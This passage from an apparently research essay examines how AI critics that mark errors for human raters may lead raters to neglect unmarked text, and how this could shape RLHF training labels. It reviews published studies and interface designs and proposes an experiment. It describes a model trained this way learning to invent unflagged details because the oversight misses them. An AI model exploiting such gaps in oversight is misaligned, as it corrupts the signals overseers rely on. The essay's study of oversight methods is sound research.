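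The evidence is mixed on whether AI critics miss errors that they share with the model they are checking. *ACT as Human* (2025), which concerns AI labelling of data, found that criticism from a different model worked better than a model's criticism of its own output, and suggests that models favour their own work. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's guidance did not help people check GPT-4's claims. However, it is often easier to recognise a mistake than to avoid it, and CriticGPT caught many bugs that ChatGPT had written, so a common origin does not hide every error.

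Raters may share these errors. The model in the summary experiment was trained on critiques written by the same pool of labellers it later assisted. Its critiques could remind them of flaws they knew how to recognise, but it had little chance to learn about flaws that none of them noticed.

### How well language models place marks

CriticGPT was a specialised system, but many developers will ask a general language model to mark errors. Kasner and colleagues tested six such models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on three tasks. The models marked mistakes in texts generated from data such as weather forecasts, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles.

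The models agreed moderately with human annotators overall. The researchers measured agreement with γ (gamma), which compares the position and category of marks and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On propaganda, the best model reached 0.16, about half the 0.31 between expert annotators. On the texts generated from data, the agreement of o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 with human annotators mostly matched or exceeded that between two crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test.

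Matching crowd workers was not a high standard, since 45.3 percent of a sample of 108 of their marks were correct. Members of the research team examined 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5 percent correct and another 9.2 percent partly correct. Among marks by models that reason at length before answering, 56.4 percent were correct. Some of the models' wrong marks gave the wrong category for a real problem, while others wrongly flagged rounded numbers or statements that the model had misread. In a few cases, a model marked a passage but wrote in its explanation that the passage was correct.

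The model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with the human marks by only 51 percent of their length, and by 24 percent when the category also had to match. Models and people therefore often marked different real errors. Using both could catch more errors than using either alone, but only if people keep looking for errors outside the model's marks.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, although the study by Kasner and colleagues appeared in workshop proceedings in March 2026. Newer models very likely mark errors better. But the texts that raters judge also come from newer models, and Saunders and colleagues found that more capable models write answers that are harder to criticise. In their tests, models' ability to criticise grew faster than this difficulty, though they saw no strong reason to expect this to continue.

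### From missed errors to training labels

Errors that raters miss can change what a model learns. Suppose raters compare two answers that are equally good except that one contains an error. Raters who notice the error choose the other answer, and the rest choose at random. If a share d of raters notice the error, raters choose the error-free answer in (1 + d)/2 of the comparisons.

Developers commonly fit a reward model so that the odds of one answer beating another depend on the difference between their scores. The difference that matches these results is:

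penalty for the error = ln[(1 + d)/(1 − d)]

The table uses the detection rates from the invented example in the first section.

| Error | Raters who notice | Error-free answer wins | Penalty in the reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the critic | 85% | 92.5% | 2.51 |
| On a page without marks | 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Unmarked, with marks elsewhere | 30% | 65% | 0.62 |

Suppose that inventing a plausible detail makes an answer seem more complete, which adds 0.8 to its score. When raters see no marks, the penalty for inventing details is larger than this gain, so training discourages it. If the critic never marks invented details and raters rely on its marks, the penalty falls to 0.62 and training encourages invention. This can happen even while raters catch more errors in total, because the critic has improved detection of every other kind. The language model needs no information about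 the critic, because its answers vary and training favours those that score well.

OpenAI says that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems that CriticGPT has invented. If raters accept a critic's recurring complaint about harmless code, a reward model trained on their ratings learns to penalise such code.

Several things could weaken these effects. The reward model sees the answers without the marks, so it may learn from the marked errors to penalize false statements in general, including similar ones that were not marked. Developers can also retrain the critic. While collecting data, OpenAI twice updated the critic that its contractors worked against, and each time the contractors looked for bugs that the new version missed. Retraining could close many of the critic's gaps, but only after someone finds them, and raters who check only the marked passages won't. Jain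 and colleagues argue that a team of people and AI may be harder for a model to exploit than either alone, because their weaknesses differ. This argument fails to the extent that people check only the passages the AI marks.

None of this has direct experimental support. McAleese and colleagues said the right test would be to train one model on labels from raters with a critic and another on labels from raters without one, then compare the two. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data. They also noted that critics may introduce new and consistent biases into the labels, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

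In their one test of the labels themselves, the researchers took difficult programming problems and paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critics were outmatched, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find correct solutions, while each critique was a single attempt. The critics may have failed to mark the decisive bug, in which case the result is weak evidence of how raters treat unmarked text. It still shows that a critic can lose its value on the hardest comparisons, where unaided raters are also least accurate.

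It is unclear how many training labels come from raters who see critiques. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to add models like CriticGPT to its labelling process. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods of this kind in production, though companies publish little about how they collect ratings.

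Some researchers leave out the rater altogether. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from a weaker model directly as training signals for a stronger one, and the gains depend on filtering the critiques for quality. Filtering cannot add comments on errors that the critic missed, and no rater reads the answer, so those errors stay in the training signal unless some other check catches them.

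## Interface designs meant to keep unmarked text checked

To keep evaluators checking unmarked text, designers can make marks less absolute, show them later, leave out the verdict, or arrange a separate check of the unmarked text. All of these take time or money, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than rating long texts.

### Highlights that follow the marker's confidence

When only some passages are boxed, a reader can't tell which unboxed passages fell just short of the marker's threshold and which it scored as safe. Soft highlighting tints everything, more strongly where the marker rates a target as more likely. Kneusel and Mozer compared it with hard highlighting (boxes, or a single strong shade) in seven experiments with online workers.

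In the first four experiments, people searched grids of handwritten digits for the digit 2. A simulated classifier gave every digit a confidence score between 0 and 1, and digits with higher scores appeared darker against a light blue background. The researchers set the classifier's quality as a d′ value, and the first experiment used six levels from 0, where the tints were random, to 9.24, where they were almost perfect. At the second-lowest level, 0.75, the classifier was wrong about 36 percent of the time.

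Each grid in the first experiment had 100 digits, including ten 2s, and people had 15 seconds to click on the 2s. Even the weak classifier, with a d′ of 0.75, seemed to help. Halfway through, people had found 54 percent of the 2s, compared with 49 percent on plain grids. The researchers say they looked through the data for such differences, and they advise caution.

The third experiment compared soft and hard highlights at three low quality levels, from 0.75 to 1.25. For the hard version, the program drew every digit scoring above 0.5 in the darkest shade and the rest in a pale but readable one. The 41 participants found more targets with soft highlights at all three levels, by a small to medium margin. Hard highlights were barely better than none.

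People knew there were ten targets in these grids, so they never had to decide when to stop. In the fourth experiment, each grid had zero, one or two 2s, and people pressed a button when they thought they were done. The classifier's d′ was 0, 1.69, 3.07 or 5.77. On grids with two targets, people found significantly more with better classifiers. On grids with one target, the trend was the same but could have been chance. Random tints seemed slightly worse than none. On grids with no target, people searched for about the same time with or without highlights, so there was no sign that tints made them give up early. However, this experiment had no hard highlights for comparison, and a buzzer sounded whenever someone missed a target, which raters normally don't get.

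In the last three experiments, people looked for McDonald's restaurants in satellite photographs, with highlights from a real neural network. In one, 90 people found 71 percent of the restaurants with soft highlights, 63 percent with boxes and 44 percent with neither. The network scored some restaurants below 0.5, so they got no box, like unmarked errors. People found more of these with soft highlights than with boxes or plain photographs. They did not miss more of them with boxes than with plain photographs, although the researchers had expected this from the radiology studies. The instructions in an earlier experiment in the series said that the restaurant might be outside all the boxes, and a similar warning may have helped here.

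Soft highlights had drawbacks too. With them, people spent 11.3 seconds on photographs with no restaurant, compared with 9.4 seconds without highlights. When the researchers withheld feedback until people had submitted an answer, both kinds of highlight led to more false alarms.

A faint tint can only help with errors that score too low to be flagged but not close to zero. Of the roughly 147 errors that Zhang and colleagues' sampling procedure left unflagged, 56 had scores of 0.2 or more, so a graded tint would show them faintly. It would do little for the other 91, which the model's samples rarely contradicted.

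### Uncertainty for words, reasoning steps or whole answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* randomly assigned 192 people to four groups of 48 and asked them eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words tinted red and could adjust the threshold for tinting. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web.

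| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Tinting words red led people to agree with the AI significantly more often, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. This may be because most words in an answer stay untinted and so look correct, but the experiment did not test this.

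By contrast, people who saw the diagram clicked on links for an estimated 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. The paper's estimates of link clicks vary between analyses, so the size of the drop is uncertain. People who saw the diagram checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that these participants treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

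None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The word scores came from the probabilities the model assigned while writing, whereas the other two displays used the model's own stated estimates, and each display had its own visual form. Any difference between them therefore can't be attributed to level of detail alone. The experiment also recorded only one verdict per answer, not which passages people had checked.

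### Marks after a first reading or on request

An interface can hide the marks until the rater has submitted a first verdict. In radiology, marks shown after a first reading had little effect on performance, while marks shown from the start made it worse. Jain and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make their own decision first.

In the invented example, the marker's recall is 0.6 and raters catch 85 percent of marked errors. If raters first catch 50 percent of the errors on a clean page and keep those findings when the marks appear, total detection would be 0.51 + 0.20 = 0.71, compared with 0.63 when the marks are there from the start. All of this gain comes from unmarked errors, and it disappears if raters skim the clean page because they know marks are coming. The interface could lock the first set of findings so that raters can't withdraw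 a correct one just because the marker didn't flag it. This design requires a second pass through every answer.

Another option is to show marks only when the rater asks. Kneusel and Mozer cite research in which software that gave radiologists a suspicion score on request helped them tell cancers from harmless features better than ordinary marks did. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tried the idea at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests (proposed changes to a program), one with an AI summary and possible problems supplied before they started, and the other with an AI assistant that only responded to their questions. The researchers built the second version because Tufano and colleagues had concluded that supplied comments draw reviewers away from other code.

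Most developers preferred the upfront review, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some preferred the on-request version for code they knew well. The researchers collected opinions and did not count the bugs that reviewers found. Large, unfamiliar changes also have the most unmarked code, and reviewers are least likely to notice a missed bug in them, so developers may prefer upfront reviews where they are riskiest. But on-request help also has a weakness, because people can only ask about problems they already suspect.

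One developer worried that by concentrating on the AI's suggestions, "maybe I could miss something else". The developer proposed that the assistant summarise the code, the reviewer look for problems alone, and the reviewer then ask it whether there are any others. This would keep the overview that developers valued and still give the code one reading without marks. The researchers did not test this design.

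### Review by risk

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with the software company JetBrains and 17 practitioners to design a way to review AI-written changes that span several files. Reviewers start with an overview of the whole change, then look at individual files, then at "chunks", the smallest sets of edits that can be added without breaking the program. The interface rates a line as riskier if developers have rarely changed it. An AI judge also checks the change, and its verdicts appear as red, yellow and green lights.

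Two of these features could help keep unmarked code checked. Chunks let the reviewer approve each part separately, which makes it harder to skip a whole file. A line's history does not depend on the judge's verdict, so a line the judge rates harmless can still stand out. The green light could have the opposite effect, because it would also appear on errors the judge missed. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's verdicts are AI output and say the interface should present them as probabilities.

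Practitioners viewed an animated prototype and answered a survey, which had 43 responses left after 54 that appeared to be AI-generated were discarded. Of the remaining respondents, 67 percent agreed that the tool would help them assess how trustworthy a code change was, and 63 percent expected it to take less effort than their current tools. Nobody used it to find bugs, so the survey can't show whether reviewers would save effort by skipping safe code or by skipping code that merely had no warning.

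### Evidence instead of verdicts

In tests by Jain and colleagues, quoted evidence helped raters without misleading them. When raters saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or a confidence score, their accuracy fell on sentences the AI had got wrong. The drop was smaller when they saw only the verdict, and could have been due to chance. Showing raters two opposing analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not, neither helped nor hurt their accuracy. Raters may have ignored the analyses.

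Evidence alone leaves the judgement to the rater, so it does not mark any sentence as correct. In a long answer, though, the interface would have to supply evidence for every sentence. If only suspicious sentences had it, raters might assume the rest needed no checking. Checking every sentence this way could be slow, since raters with evidence judged about 15 sentences an hour in a follow-up on sentences the AI had found difficult.

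An interface can also offer several possible answers instead of one verdict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. Their 5.3-point improvement on questions it got wrong could be due to chance.

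*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, collected judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. Some raters saw three possible answers in random order, without the model's confidence. On questions the model had got wrong, the majority verdict of three raters was correct 20.6 percent of the time with this help, compared with 36.7 percent without it. In one set of questions about lying, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the lower accuracy.

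Both teams also tried a method that resembles marked text more closely. The model divides a question into parts, fills in the answers it is confident about, and asks the person to answer the rest. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 25 points on questions about long passages, based on at most 30 questions. The method produced no gain on tasks that involved detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered the conversation's topic but not whether the AI was being deceptive.

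In the version Shi and colleagues tested, people could also edit the answers the model had filled in. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96 percent of the parts, and in most sessions it left none for the rater. Across all tasks, raters were right on 21.8 percent of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 36.2 percent when they worked without help. If raters treat unmarked passages the way they seem to have treated these filled-in parts, inviting them to edit everything will not be enough to make them check it.

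### Telling raters how much the marker misses

Developers could tell raters what share of errors the marker misses, which raters can't work out from the marks. A count would probably be easier to use than a percentage. If the marker had a recall of 0.6 on the hypothetical answer with 100 passages and ten errors, developers could tell raters that about four of the 90 or so unmarked passages are probably wrong.

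There is some reason to doubt that warnings are enough. Jain and colleagues warned raters that the AI's analysis might miss some claims and that its verdict might be wrong. Raters still relied too much on verdicts shown with a confidence score, although that score was never above 62 percent on the sentences analysed. These raters judged one sentence at a time, and a general warning about a whole page would be even easier to forget.

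The recall estimate given to raters also has to be accurate for the text they are rating. Estimates of a translation marker's recall depend on how strict the human raters are, and a developer who quotes a flattering estimate will encourage unwarranted trust.

### Seeding errors in unmarked text

Developers can also insert errors into unmarked passages and tell raters afterwards which ones they missed. This shows raters that the marker misses errors. It may also make them more careful with marked text, as an obvious miss by the marker seems to have done for the translators in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment.

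Seeding also makes errors in unmarked text more common. In the hypothetical answer, four added errors would raise the error rate in unmarked passages from about 4.5 to 9 percent. The developer can also directly measure how many unmarked errors raters catch, though the measure is rough for any individual. A rater who catches 30 percent in the long run could easily score from 10 to 50 percent on a set of 20. That is enough to identify someone who never reads unmarked text, but not to rank careful raters.

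The main drawback of seeding an error is that it changes the answer being rated. The developer has to discard that rating or collect another on the original answer, so that the reward model does not learn from the altered text. Raters may also learn to look for the kinds of error that people think to insert, as OpenAI's critic did, or leave some errors they notice unreported because reporting them takes effort.

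### Sending unmarked text to a second rater

A second rater can read an unmarked copy of the answer. In the invented example, the first rater catches 85 percent of marked errors and 30 percent of unmarked ones, and the second catches 50 percent of both. If their misses are unrelated, the pair finds 82 percent of all errors. Two raters without marks would find 75 percent, and two with marks would find 79 percent. The 79 percent figure is probably too high, because the same marks would lead both raters to neglect the same passages.

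There are reasons to use a person for this instead of a second AI marker. Shi and colleagues found that human mistakes correlated less with a model's mistakes (0.41) than the mistakes of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, correlated with each other (0.60). A correlation of 1 would mean that both always erred on the same questions. Jain and colleagues found that the majority verdict of several raters was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters.

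Developers could save money by sending a second person only the passages where the marker was unsure, but this would miss many errors. Jain and colleagues used human verdicts for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident and accepted the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. This raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. By their figures, the AI was wrong about 111 of the 280 sentences and about 125 of the 1,638, so more than half of its mistakes were in the part that no person checked. Xu and colleagues had even less success with this approach because their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

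If the developer can't use confidence to find the missed errors, they can have the second rater check unmarked passages chosen at random. If the true error rate is 4.5 percent, a sample of 200 passages would contain about nine errors, which gives an estimated rate between 2 and 8 percent. The second rater will miss some errors, so the developer needs to adjust the estimate upwards. The developer could also show the estimate to the other raters.

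### Which designs have faced long documents

Only some of these studies used long or complicated material, and most did not score errors outside the marks.

| Design | Study | Material | Errors outside the marks scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft highlights | Kneusel and Mozer | Digit grids and satellite photographs | Yes, for targets with low scores |
| Uncertainty for words, steps or whole answers | *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | AI answers to medical questions | No, one verdict per answer |
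| Upfront or on-request reviews | Aðalsteinsson and colleagues | Two moderately sized code changes | No, opinions only |
| Review by risk | Heander and colleagues | Animated demonstration of a multi-file change | No, opinions only |
| Evidence without verdicts | Jain and colleagues | Single sentences | No, every sentence was singled out |
| Questions divided into parts | Xu and colleagues | Various, including questions on long passages | No, final answers only |

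The passages in Xu and colleagues' study come closest to a long document, but people used them to answer a question and did not search them for errors. The results may not carry over to raters who check every paragraph of a long AI answer.

### An experiment with matched errors

A decisive experiment would start with realistic documents of about 2,000 words, each with 40 passages that a rater can check. The researchers would insert more errors than they need and have a separate group of raters check the documents without any marks. They would then use each error's detection rate to select ten per document, in five pairs of similar difficulty. Some pairs should be easy and others hard, because raters who skim may still catch obvious errors.

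A program would then mark one randomly chosen error from each pair, leaving the other five unmarked, and would also mark two correct passages as false flags. A control group would see the same documents with no marks. Each error would appear in all three conditions, so its difficulty could not distort the comparison. Further groups could see three or nine of the ten errors marked, to test whether people check the rest less when the marker is better.

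The researchers would score three things separately for marked and unmarked text:

- **Detection.** Raters must point to the error and say what is wrong. The researchers also count the correct passages that raters reject, to tell better checking from a greater readiness to object.
- **Time.** An eye tracker records how long each rater spends on each passage. The software also logs whether they open a source.
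- **Confidence.** After the rating, raters estimate how likely each of several accepted passages is to be correct, before they learn which errors they missed.

Raters' confidence scores should be compared with the accuracy of the passages they accept. If an interface marks five errors and two correct passages, 33 passages remain unmarked, five of them errors. If raters catch 30 percent of the unmarked errors and reject nothing correct, an average of 3.5 errors remain among 31.5 accepted passages, so their average confidence should be about 89 percent. If they report 97 percent, they trust the unmarked text too much.

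Together, the three measures would separate the main explanations. If marks make people spend less time on unmarked passages and catch fewer errors there, neglect is the likely cause. If people spend as long on those passages but miss more errors and feel more confident than the benchmark justifies, it is more likely that they take the absence of a mark as a sign that the text is correct. If they catch as many errors as the control group in the same time, the marks have not measurably harmed checking.

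The experiment would need enough raters to detect a small effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent in unmarked errors caught, each group needs about 93 judgements, or 19 raters with five errors each. Detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent takes about 1,560 judgements per group, or more than 300 raters. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. If ordinary marks did cause harm, the researchers could add groups with soft highlights, a compulsory first reading, or evidence for every passage, and use the same errors to see which designs reduced the harm and how much time each took.
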